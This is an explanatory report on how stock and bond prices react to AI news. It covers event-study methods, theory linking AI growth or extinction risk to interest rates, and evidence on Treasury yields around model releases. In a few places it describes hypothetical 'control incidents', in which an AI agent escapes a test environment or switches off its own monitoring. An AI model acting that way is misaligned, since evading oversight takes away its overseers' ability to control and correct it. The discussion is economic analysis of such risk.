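# What asset price reactions to AI news reveal about market expectations of AI risk

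## How price reactions are measured and which AI news is compared

The price of a share or bond depends on what buyers and sellers expect to happen, so a price change after news breaks roughly measures how far the news altered those expectations. Economists have long used such changes to estimate things they can't observe directly, such as the damage a new regulation does to an industry. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and if they thought AI systems might one day act against their makers' intentions, or beyond anyone's control, news about that possibility should move prices.

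The standard tool is the event study, which compares an asset's price move around a piece of news with the move expected without the news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method to James Dolley, who in 1933 looked at 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) found 565 papers reporting event-study results in five journals between 1974 and 2000, and noted that the basic format had not changed since a classic 1969 paper. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still gives essentially the same formulas.

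### Why only the surprise counts

Investors trade on what they expect, so the price already reflects an expected event by the time it happens. The price moves in response to the gap between the news and what investors expected.

MacKinlay shows this with company earnings. He compared 600 quarterly announcements by the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993 with the average of analysts' forecasts. He classed an announcement as good news if earnings beat the forecast by more than 2.5%, bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5%, and no news otherwise. After removing the effect of general market movements, he found that good-news shares rose 0.965% on average on the day of the announcement and bad-news shares fell 0.679%. No-news shares fell 0.091%, which is indistinguishable from zero, although some of those firms may well have reported high profits that analysts had already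 forecast.

Information also leaks before announcements. The good-news shares gained about 1.0% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, roughly as much as on the day itself, so measuring only the announcement day would have missed about half of the reaction.

The price reaction to an AI release depends on how likely investors thought the release was. Suppose a company is worth 100 without a new model and 110 with it, and investors put the chance of a release at 80%. The shares then trade at about 108. If the company releases the model, they rise 1.9% to 110, although the model adds 10% to the company's value. If it cancels the model, they fall 7.4% to 100. A widely expected release can therefore move the share price much less than its cancellation would.

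The same arithmetic makes a flat price hard to interpret on its own. If an AI developer's shares don't move after one of its systems escapes a test environment, investors may think the escape was harmless, or they may have expected such escapes and already been paying less for the shares.

### What a price change contains

Even a clean surprise can move a price for several reasons. A share is worth the sum of its expected future dividends, each discounted back to today:

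$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{E[D_k]}{(1+r_k+p_k)^k}$$

Here $E[D_k]$ is the dividend investors expect in year $k$, $r_k$ is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) for that horizon, and $p_k$ is the risk premium, the extra average return investors require for holding an asset that does badly in bad times. News can change any of these three terms.

*A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables* (Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2025) illustrates how much stock prices move when expected dividends or discount rates change. If the dividend expected in year 10 accounts for 2% of today's price, a 10% increase in investors' forecast of that dividend alone raises the price by 0.2%. If dividends from year 10 onward account for 90% of the price, a one-percentage-point rise in the discount rate for year 10 alone lowers the price by about 0.9%, because every dividend from that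 year onward loses value. The paper estimates that the large US market decline of 2008 came from higher risk premia and lower expected earnings, while the similar-looking decline of 2022 came from higher real interest rates.

News about future cash flows explains a larger share of the variance in a typical company's returns than in the market's. *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns* (Campbell, 1991) estimates that cash-flow news explained only a third to a half of the variance of unexpected returns on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1988, and that news about future expected returns explained the rest. For a typical company, *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* estimates that cash-flow news contributes over twice as much variance as changes in expected returns. Cash-flow news also tends to be specific to each firm, while news about expected returns is highly correlated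 across firms.

When one AI company's shares drop on a day when the market is calm, the most likely explanation is that investors expect the company to earn less, for example because it lost a customer, was sued or delayed a product. If investors had become more worried about the economy as a whole, many companies' shares would tend to fall at once.

### An event study step by step

The first step is to date the news, which is often hard. If a company publishes a statement after the stock exchange closes, the price reacts a day later, so MacKinlay recommends an event window (the days over which one measures the price change) that includes at least the day of the announcement and the day after. A reporter may also break the story before the company confirms it, so the price may move early. Longer windows capture more of these early and late reactions, but also more unrelated news. Kothari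 and Warner consider tests over short windows fairly trouble-free but urge great caution with windows of a year or more.

Next comes an estimate of the share's normal return, meaning the return one would expect on that day had the news not arrived. The usual choice is the market model, a straight line fitted to past daily returns:

$$R_{i,t}=\alpha_i+\beta_i R_{m,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

$R_{i,t}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $R_{m,t}$ is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The slope $\beta_i$, or beta, measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the share's average drift, usually close to zero over a single day, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the part of the return that the line doesn't explain. The researcher fits the line on an estimation window that ends before the event window starts, so that the event doesn't affect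 the estimate of normal returns. MacKinlay suggests 120 trading days and uses 250 in his example; *Quantitative Methods in Finance* uses about one year.

Subtracting the normal return from the actual one leaves the abnormal return:

$$AR_{i,t}=R_{i,t}-(\hat\alpha_i+\hat\beta_i R_{m,t})$$

Suppose a hypothetical AI company has a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero. On the day news of an incident breaks, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 3%. Given the company's beta, its shares would ordinarily have fallen 1.5% that day. The abnormal return is therefore −3% − (−1.5%) = −1.5%, so half of the 3% drop is attributed to the market rather than the incident.

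If the window covers several days, the researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return (CAR). Say that on the second day the market rises 1% and the company's shares rise 0.5%. A gain of 1.5% would have been normal, so the day's abnormal return is −1.0%, and the CAR falls from −1.5% to −2.5% even though the shares rose that day.

The last step is to ask whether chance could easily have produced a number of that size. Shares bounce around for all sorts of reasons, and the scatter of $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ in the estimation window indicates by how much. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the window has $L$ days, the test statistic is

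$$\theta=\frac{CAR}{\sigma\sqrt{L}}$$

and by convention a value beyond about ±1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. Give the invented company a daily $\sigma$ of 1.2%, which is unremarkable for a technology share. Then $\theta$ = −2.5 / (1.2 × √2), or about −1.5. That is well short of the threshold, for a price drop that would certainly have made the news. A placebo test comes at the same question more directly: repeat the calculation on dates without the news and see how often the result is as large. With this $\sigma$, an abnormal return of 1.5% or more in either direction would turn up on about one ordinary day in five.

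This is why MacKinlay warns that a test on one event for one company is unlikely to be useful. His earnings study worked because it averaged over many announcements, including 189 pieces of good news. Across those 189, the random noise mostly cancelled and the standard error shrank to 0.104%, so the 0.965% gain produced a test statistic of 9.28. There have been far fewer serious incidents with AI systems. Averaging over many companies on the same day helps less than one might hope, because their shares tend to move together.

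A more basic limitation is that the subtraction removes whatever moved the market as a whole. This is useful for measuring how badly an incident hurt one firm. But a growing fear that AI might wreck the entire economy would push down nearly all shares together, and much of that fall would be included in the market model's estimate of a normal return. Detecting such a fear requires examining the market index itself, or bonds, for which theory makes separate predictions.

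### Four kinds of AI news

Investors have reason to treat different kinds of AI news differently. Capability news changes beliefs about what AI can do or how fast it is improving. Examples include the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, other model releases, and surprising test results.

An ordinary failure is an AI product working badly in a way that any product might, such as a chatbot giving customers false information or a hiring tool discriminating. The harm may be grave, but the system stays within the bounds its operators set. In a control incident, the system goes outside those bounds, as when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) breaks out of a test environment or switches off its own monitoring.

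Slowdown news is news that makes slower AI development more likely, such as training pauses, government orders and public calls for restraint. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and said publicly that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. According to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, this episode set off an outpouring of concern.

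The comparison between ordinary failures and control incidents is the most useful one for judging whether investors care about control itself. Both kinds of event can drive away customers and create legal trouble. If investors do care about control, a control incident should move prices more than an ordinary failure with the same commercial cost, or move different prices, such as those of rival developers whose systems might do the same thing. If the two reactions look alike, investors are probably pricing liability and reputational damage.

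Some events fit more than one category of AI news. An agent that escapes its test environment by finding an unknown software flaw, for example, has shown both a failure of control and an impressive ability. Investors might sell because of the failure and buy because of the ability, so the net price change could be close to zero.

### What "AI risk" means to investors

Newspapers often report that AI fears have hit the stock market, but they rarely mean fears of losing control of AI. In early 2026 Wall Street coined the phrase "AI scare trade" for a run of sell-offs. Gulf Times' *‘AI scare trade’ grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns* describes two fears behind it, neither of them about loss of control. One was that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon were spending too much on data centers. The other, which assumes that AI works very well, was that AI agents would replace white-collar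 workers and disrupt whole industries. Software developers' shares were among the worst hit. Investors were so nervous that one gloomy research memo set off a drop in the S&P 500 at the end of February.

Corporate disclosures have the same ambiguity. Gulf Times cites Conference Board figures showing that 83% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a "material risk" to their business at the end of 2025, up from 12% in 2023. But a company might list AI because of competitors, hackers or copyright suits, and the total doesn't separate these reasons.

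Researchers draw finer distinctions. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, which sorts them into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm (job losses belong here)
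- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Control risk is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend (misalignment) or act beyond human control. It falls within the last of these domains, which also includes ordinary unreliability. Misuse is different because the AI system is following instructions, as when a criminal uses one to write malware.

Shen also explains that the distinction matters for prices because an investor who holds many companies is little affected by a harm to only one of them, so such harms should earn no risk premium. Holding many companies does not protect the investor from a danger that hits most of them at once. A chatbot blunder is plainly the first kind of harm. Control risk could be either kind, depending on whether one imagines a rogue agent that embarrasses its owner or, at the extreme, existential risk, meaning human extinction or a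 comparably permanent catastrophe.

Investors and the wider public also seem to worry about different things. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Scripps News reported that investors feared an AI bubble, while the public worried that AI threatens lives and livelihoods (*Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

### Which AI developers have a share price

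An event study needs a traded price, and two of the most important AI developers had none for most of the AI boom. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, under the ticker ANT. The offer price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Coxon resigned in September, before the listing, so investors could not react by selling Anthropic shares on the stock market.

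SpaceX joined Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. Ruwitch (2026) calls it a rocket and AI company in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*. It sold shares at $135 and closed its first day around $161, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026). Its share price reflects its AI business, which makes the Grok models, but also its launch business.

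OpenAI remains private. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a possible listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. Garfinkle quotes him as saying that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Concern about AI safety therefore helped delay a share price that researchers could use to look for such concern among investors.

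A newly listed stock takes nearly six months to fill a 120-day estimation window. SpaceX had enough trading history only around the start of December 2026, and Anthropic won't until about May 2027. Before a stock has that much history, researchers must use a cruder method, which assumes an alpha of zero and a beta of one and subtracts the market's return from the stock's. MacKinlay describes this method for such cases but advises against it when there is an alternative.

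For earlier dates, and still for OpenAI, they rely on listed proxies, which are publicly traded companies whose shares partly reflect the value of a private lab. Microsoft and SoftBank own stakes in OpenAI. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Alphabet also has a leading lab of its own, Google DeepMind. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, so its shares respond more to the overall pace of AI investment than to the fortunes of any one developer. Proxies do react to news about private labs. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) notes that SoftBank's shares fell when reports in June 2026 suggested that OpenAI might delay its listing.

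The signal is weak, though. If a lab loses a fifth of its value after an incident, and the proxy's stake in the lab makes up 5% of the proxy's own value, the proxy should fall by 1%. That is less than the ordinary daily noise of the invented company above. The proxy may also have reasons to rise. Alphabet competes with OpenAI, so an incident at OpenAI could send customers to Alphabet while also making investors more nervous about AI companies in general.

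## What asset prices should do if investors fear losing control of AI

A single company's share price reveals little about a fear that concerns everybody, because the market model subtracts most of the effect such a fear would have. Several economists have looked at bonds instead, starting from an argument that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published in January 2023. *AGI and the EMH* claimed that real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world within a few decades, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors could know.)

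### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

People lend money because they want to have it later. Somebody who expects to be either far richer or dead in ten years has little reason to save now. In both cases, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate.

Economists write this as an equation, which in one common form is

$$r\approx\rho+p+\gamma g-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

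Here $r$ is the real interest rate, and $\rho$ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The annual probability of extinction is $p$ (unrelated to the risk premium $p_k$ in the earlier share-price formula). Expected annual consumption growth is $g$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of how unsure people are about it. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With $\gamma=2$, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter.

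With $\gamma=2$, impatience of 1%, growth of 1%, a standard deviation of 2% and no extinction risk, the formula gives $r$ = 1 + 0 + 2 − 0.08, or 2.92%. If investors come to believe in a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, the rate rises by 0.1 points, to 3.02%. Expecting growth to be 0.05 points faster would raise it by the same amount, because $\gamma$ doubles the effect of growth, so someone who sees only the bond yield can't tell which belief changed.

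The post takes 30% annual growth as its benchmark for what AI could do if it served human aims. With $\gamma=1$, going from 2% growth to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%, whereas real rates in the post's data never exceeded 5%.

The argument doesn't depend much on this particular equation. The longer treatment in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) covers models in which some people can't borrow, models with overlapping generations, and several kinds of preferences. It identifies two main ways the growth link can fail even without extra uncertainty. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors', growth that lifts everyone doesn't make them less eager to save. And if AI keeps producing new goods worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become.

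Some writers have discussed the second exception. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth is not one thing, so faster growth need not raise rates. A reply to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepted that new goods weaken the inference, but suggested that most investors expecting an AI boom would probably still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. That is plausible for familiar goods, but less certain for a treatment that adds decades of life.

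Neither exception affects the extinction term, because people gain nothing by saving for a year in which nobody is alive, however they feel about their neighbors or new goods. The theory is therefore stronger for control risk than for growth.

Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that households' wealth when automation arrives determines how much AI labor they will control. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% otherwise. In a later model by the same economist, the safe rate instead falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*,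 explain the mechanism: AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may end up poorer.

The 2023 post had anticipated a similar objection. It replied that prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save should dominate. The disagreement is about whether the people who expect to get rich determine the price of safe bonds.

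### Uncertainty and disasters that people survive

The last term of the formula is negative because people who are unsure how rich they will be save more in case things go badly, and this extra saving lowers the safe rate. Suppose AI makes the investors in the example much less sure about growth, so that the standard deviation rises from 2% to 10% while the average they expect stays at 1%. The last term then grows from 0.08 to 2 percentage points, and the real rate falls from 2.92% to 1%. Expected growth would have to be almost one percentage point higher to offset that.

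A disaster that people survive also lowers the safe rate. If there is a 1% chance each year that an out-of-control AI system wrecks enough infrastructure to halve consumption, the safe rate falls by about three percentage points when $\gamma=2$. This is because a dollar would be worth four times as much to the survivors, which makes a bond that still pays very attractive. A 1% annual chance of extinction instead raises the safe rate by about one point.

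So fear of losing control of AI has no single effect on bond yields. In this example, if the survivable disaster were a third as likely as extinction, their effects would cancel and yields would not move. The result also depends on the government still paying its debts. If investors expect an AI disaster to end in default, or in humans losing their property to the people or AI in charge, the bond offers no protection and its yield should rise.

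### Prices when nobody is left to collect

A more general way to see all this uses the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in each possible future. The price of any asset is the average, over all possible futures, of its payoff multiplied by this factor. In the standard model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the factor for a date $h$ years ahead is

$$M_{t,t+h}=\beta^h\,\frac{u'(C_{t+h})}{u'(C_t)}\,\mathbf{1}\{t+h\le T\}$$

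The first part, $\beta^h$, measures impatience. The fraction is the value of an extra unit of consumption at the future date divided by its value now, so it is larger in poorer futures. The last part equals one up to a date $T$ and zero afterward. $T$ is the date when investments stop mattering to anyone, either because humanity is extinct or because everybody already has everything they want, and both endings have the same effect on prices.

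A safe bond pays one unit in every future, so its price is the average of $M$. Suppose a bond that pays a dollar in ten years costs 75 cents, a yield of 2.92%. If investors come to believe there is a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, then over ten years the bond becomes worthless to them in about 1% of futures. Its price falls by 1%, to 74.25 cents, and its yield rises to 3.02%, matching the formula's result.

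A higher probability of extinction lowers the price of every payment due on the same date by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi use this to test whether extinction risk alone explains a price change. They compare the prices of two assets that pay out in the same year, such as an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS, a Treasury bond whose payments rise with inflation. If only the probability of extinction has changed, the ratio of the two prices stays the same, so a change in the ratio means something else has changed too. A steady ratio wouldn't prove that investors fear extinction, because expecting an age of abundance would also leave it unchanged.

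A share price is harder to interpret because the share's payoff varies. A share with a discount rate of 6% and dividends that grow 2% a year is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25 times its annual dividend. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual extinction risk would raise the discount rate to 6.1% and lower the price by 2.4%. The price would fall by the same amount if investors expected dividends to be 2.4% lower, or if they demanded an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk premium for reasons unconnected with AI, so the fall alone doesn't identify the cause.

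Faster growth can raise or lower share prices. When $\gamma=2$, an extra 0.05 percentage points of growth raises the discount rate by 0.1 points. A share then loses 1.2% of its value if dividends also grow 0.05 points faster, but gains 1.3% if they grow 0.15 points faster. Chow and colleagues add that a government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI.

### The predicted signs

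The table lists these predictions for news that changes only one belief. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields.

| What investors come to expect | Real yields on safe bonds | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Up in the basic model | Up if the companies keep the profits | Either way |
| More uncertainty about growth | Down | Either way | Either way |
| A disaster people survive | Down if governments still pay | Usually down | Usually down |
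| Extinction | Up | Down | Down |
| Slower AI development | Down if it means less growth or less extinction risk | Down, unless relief outweighs lost profits | Either way |

Extinction is the only scenario in the table in which yields clearly rise while all shares fall. But other events often produce the same combination. An unexpected interest rate increase by a central bank can do so, and the US market decline of 2022, which came from higher real rates, looked much like this.

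AI shares could rise in the case in the third row. An investor who worries that AI will take her job might buy shares in AI companies as insurance, since they would do well if that happened. Andrews and Farboodi mention work by Andrew Chen that uses this kind of hedging to explain why AI progress might raise share prices.

A pause in AI training could lower yields by reducing either expected growth or the perceived risk of extinction, so a fall in yields wouldn't show which of them investors had in mind. Share prices help a little to distinguish the two. If investors had feared extinction, a credible slowdown should raise the share prices of companies unrelated to AI. It should also raise those of companies that AI threatens to replace, such as software developers, but these would gain even if investors had never considered extinction.

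### What the level of real rates implies

The 2023 post used the level of real interest rates rather than an event study. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw little chance of either explosive growth or extinction over the next 30 to 50 years. If investors were wrong, long-term bonds were badly overpriced.

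This inference depends on real rates following growth expectations in practice. The 2023 paper tested that with professional forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected more growth, and to move with the forecasts when they changed. Averaged across the regressions in changes, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds a positive link between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth, whereas several earlier studies, using short-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative one.

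Half a point is much less than the two points implied by $\gamma=2$. Extrapolating it to a jump from 2% to 30% growth would still add about 15 points to real rates, so the case against confident expectations of explosive growth still holds. Smaller changes in expected growth would be harder to detect, because growth forecasts explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in real rates, depending on the regression.

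The evidence on extinction is thinner because no one has a record of how its probability has changed, so Chow and colleagues rely on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they are not direct evidence about interest rates. Evidence from the Cold War doesn't help, because the post reports that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, while the paper reports that Americans who did so saved more. Many people might also survive a nuclear war, so theory would allow either result.

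Real rates have risen since the post appeared. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75% at the end of March 2026. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and nothing like the rate we would see if markets shared the expectations of people in San Francisco. The 10-year real yield reached 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022.

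If nothing else had changed, and if bond payments would be worthless after either extinction or unlimited abundance, the 1.3-point rise in long-term rates would correspond to about a 12% chance of one or the other within ten years. A 50% chance would have added about seven points. Long-term rates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that investors consider transformation or extinction likely soon, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they see a one-in-ten chance of it.

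Much else has also changed. The fight against inflation matters, although expected inflation is not the direct cause, since TIPS yields already exclude it. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that at the start of December traders had fully priced in a Federal Reserve rate rise on December 9. Governments are also borrowing heavily. Wattret (2026) lists poor public finances in many major economies and upward pressure on long-term rates among the weaknesses of the world economy.

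AI itself may be raising interest rates in a more ordinary way, through investment spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Companies that borrow to build data centers compete with other borrowers for savings, and Halperin thinks this is probably pushing up rates already. The borrowing would raise yields even for an investor who thinks the boom is a mistake and has never worried about rogue AI.

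The rise extends beyond the United States. Haver Analytics describes Federal Reserve Board estimates of the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy, for eleven advanced economies. Their average fell to about −0.3% after the financial crisis and has since risen to roughly 1.2%. A worldwide fear of AI would raise rates worldwide, but so would many other things, and nobody has separated these causes using the level of rates alone. This is a good reason to study how yields change around AI news, as Andrews and Farboodi do with model releases.

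### Why prices might stay still although investors are afraid

An investor who is convinced that AI will probably kill everyone by 2045 could never collect on a bet that it will. For the same reason, no prediction-market contract can pay out after extinction. So perhaps frightened investors don't bother to trade, and prices never reflect what they believe.

Defenders of efficient markets can answer that an investor who fears losing control of AI could profit before any catastrophe. If other investors come to share her fear, yields will rise and she can gain by having bet against long-term bonds. A rise in the 30-year real yield from 2.75% to 3.75%, for example, would cut the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about a quarter. She could also borrow at a fixed long-term rate and spend the money now, which doesn't depend on anyone else agreeing with her. This reply is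 a good one if fear spreads gradually. It is weaker if she expects the danger to become obvious only when it is too late to spend her winnings, and many people who fear extinction may in practice keep saving in case they are wrong.

Limited liability is one reason an AI developer's own share price might barely react to fears of losing control of AI. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Imagine a developer worth $1 trillion with a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company and does $20 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage to others is $20 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, which is too small for an event study to detect.

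But somebody has to bear the other $20 trillion, and many of those harmed would be companies with shares of their own. Investors who hold the whole market own these companies as well as the developer, so their fear should lower the market index even if the developer's shares barely move. This reasoning covers damage to factories and power grids, but not harm to people's lives, health or political freedom, which no traded asset represents very well.

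Frightening news about AI is often also news about its capabilities, so the two effects on a developer's shares can cancel. In theory, bond yields avoid this problem, because a higher chance of extinction and faster growth both raise them. If yields don't move after such news, a believer in efficient markets can fairly conclude that investors learned little about extinction risk or growth. The exception is news that also makes the future more uncertain or a survivable disaster more likely, since these changes can lower yields. An agent's escape from a test environment could easily do both.

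The last reason is that correcting a mistake in long-term prices is slow and expensive. A fund that bets against 30-year bonds may have to wait a decade to be proved right, putting up more cash whenever prices move against it, and its clients may leave before then. Chow and colleagues replied that if the market was wrong about AI, they estimated there was easily $1 trillion to gain in US Treasury bonds alone. A pension fund that believed in short timelines also wouldn't need to place a bet, since it could just buy fewer long-term bonds. Real rates have risen since the post advised betting on them in January 2023, although deficits and the Federal Reserve may be the reason.

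The reply is convincing for large errors but much less so for small ones. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction should raise yields by 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and lower the price of that 30-year bond by only about 3%, which is too little to justify years of margin calls. The ordinary 10-year Treasury yield rose 7.4 basis points on November 27, 2026, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026), and another 5.4 in early trading on December 1. The reports on those days mentioned interest rates, oil and a rebound in shares, but not AI danger.

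## Bond yields around AI model releases

In the basic theory, real yields should rise if a new AI model makes investors expect faster growth or think extinction is more likely. Around major model releases, US yields have mostly fallen. In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 release dates between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points on average and were still lower six weeks after the release.

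The direction surprised the researchers. Andrews had thought that if they found anything, it might be rising growth expectations, according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, which describes an earlier version of the study, covering 15 releases from 2023 and 2024.

### Untangling overlapping releases

The sample covers flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four labs that most often had a model near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. The main event window covers 30 trading days on each side of a release, and Andrews and Farboodi also try 15. They start the window before the release because outsiders often see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organization that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release.

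Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily. For example, November 18, 2025 was the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first trading day after xAI's Grok 4.1 and the fourth after OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A simple average over releases would count that day's yield change several times. Andrews and Farboodi instead fit a regression to daily changes:

$$\Delta y_t=\sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-b}^{b}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\}+\varepsilon_t$$

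Here $\Delta y_t$ is the yield change on day $t$, $\tau$ runs over the release dates, and $b$ is 15 or 30. The indicator equals one when day $t$ is $j$ trading days after a release, or before it if $j$ is negative, so $\alpha_j$ measures the typical yield change on such a day. If $\alpha_0$ is −2 basis points and $\alpha_1$ is −1, a release day that comes one trading day after another release should show a change of −3 basis points. Summing the coefficients from the start of the window gives the cumulative change, much as a CAR sums daily abnormal returns.

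This assumes that the effects of different releases add up and that every release has the same effect. The assumption matters a great deal in 2025 because every trading day that year is within 30 trading days of a release, leaving no quiet days for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the solution is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

### Could chance explain the fall?

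Yields move for many reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a bank failure can easily move Treasury yields. Andrews and Farboodi use two kinds of placebo test to allow for such coincidences.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and runs the regression again. After 5,000 repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of random sets of dates that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, doubled to allow for moves in either direction. The test treats release dates as random within a year, which would be wrong if one lab's release prompts its rivals to hurry theirs.

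The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release calendar, including its clusters, and shifting it against the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It does assume that yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight releases after July 7, 2025.

Both tests treat all releases alike, although some were probably disappointments. To separate these from the rest, Andrews and Farboodi used a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when a general AI system will first meet a list of criteria, including general robotic abilities and passing a Turing test against hostile questioners. They count a release as "faster" news about AI progress if the median forecast moved to an earlier date in the 15 trading days on either side of the release,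 and as "slower" news if it moved to a later date.

The table gives p-values corrected for testing many maturities and two types of bond at once. The correction compares the most extreme result across all the bonds with the most extreme result from each placebo calendar.

| Releases | Permutation, 15-day window | Permutation, 30-day window | Time shift, 15-day window | Time shift, 30-day window |
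|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four results is significant at the usual 5% level. Doubling the smaller p-value in each pair to allow for trying two windows, the correction suggested in the paper, gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time shift. This is suggestive but not strong evidence. The p-values for the "faster" releases are lower, at 0.014 and 0.06.

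The significant results come mostly from the shorter window, although Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer one. They explain that the longer window is noisier and that yields begin to fall only 10 to 15 trading days before a release. The earlier version of the paper also measured changes over 15 trading days, so they probably didn't add the shorter window to get significant results from the new data. It is a little hard to explain why yields fall so early, though. Leaks could be the cause, but METR got access to GPT-4.5 only a week before its release, and something unrelated that tends to precede releases would produce the same pattern.

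Yields still fall around "faster" releases after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The fall at long maturities also remains significant when compared with placebo dates drawn only from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or the publication dates of major economic statistics. Leaving out any one, two or three releases doesn't reverse this fall, although leaving out some combinations of two or three makes it insignificant. Yields moved in the same direction around the "faster" releases of 2025 as around those of the two earlier periods.

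### Why only "faster" releases show a fall

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially with 17 and 13 releases. A more direct check is to correlate shifts in the forecast with changes in yields. Over the 15-day windows, larger shifts went with larger changes. The rank correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries, with a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all maturities. Over the 30-day windows, the correlation was weak and far from significant.

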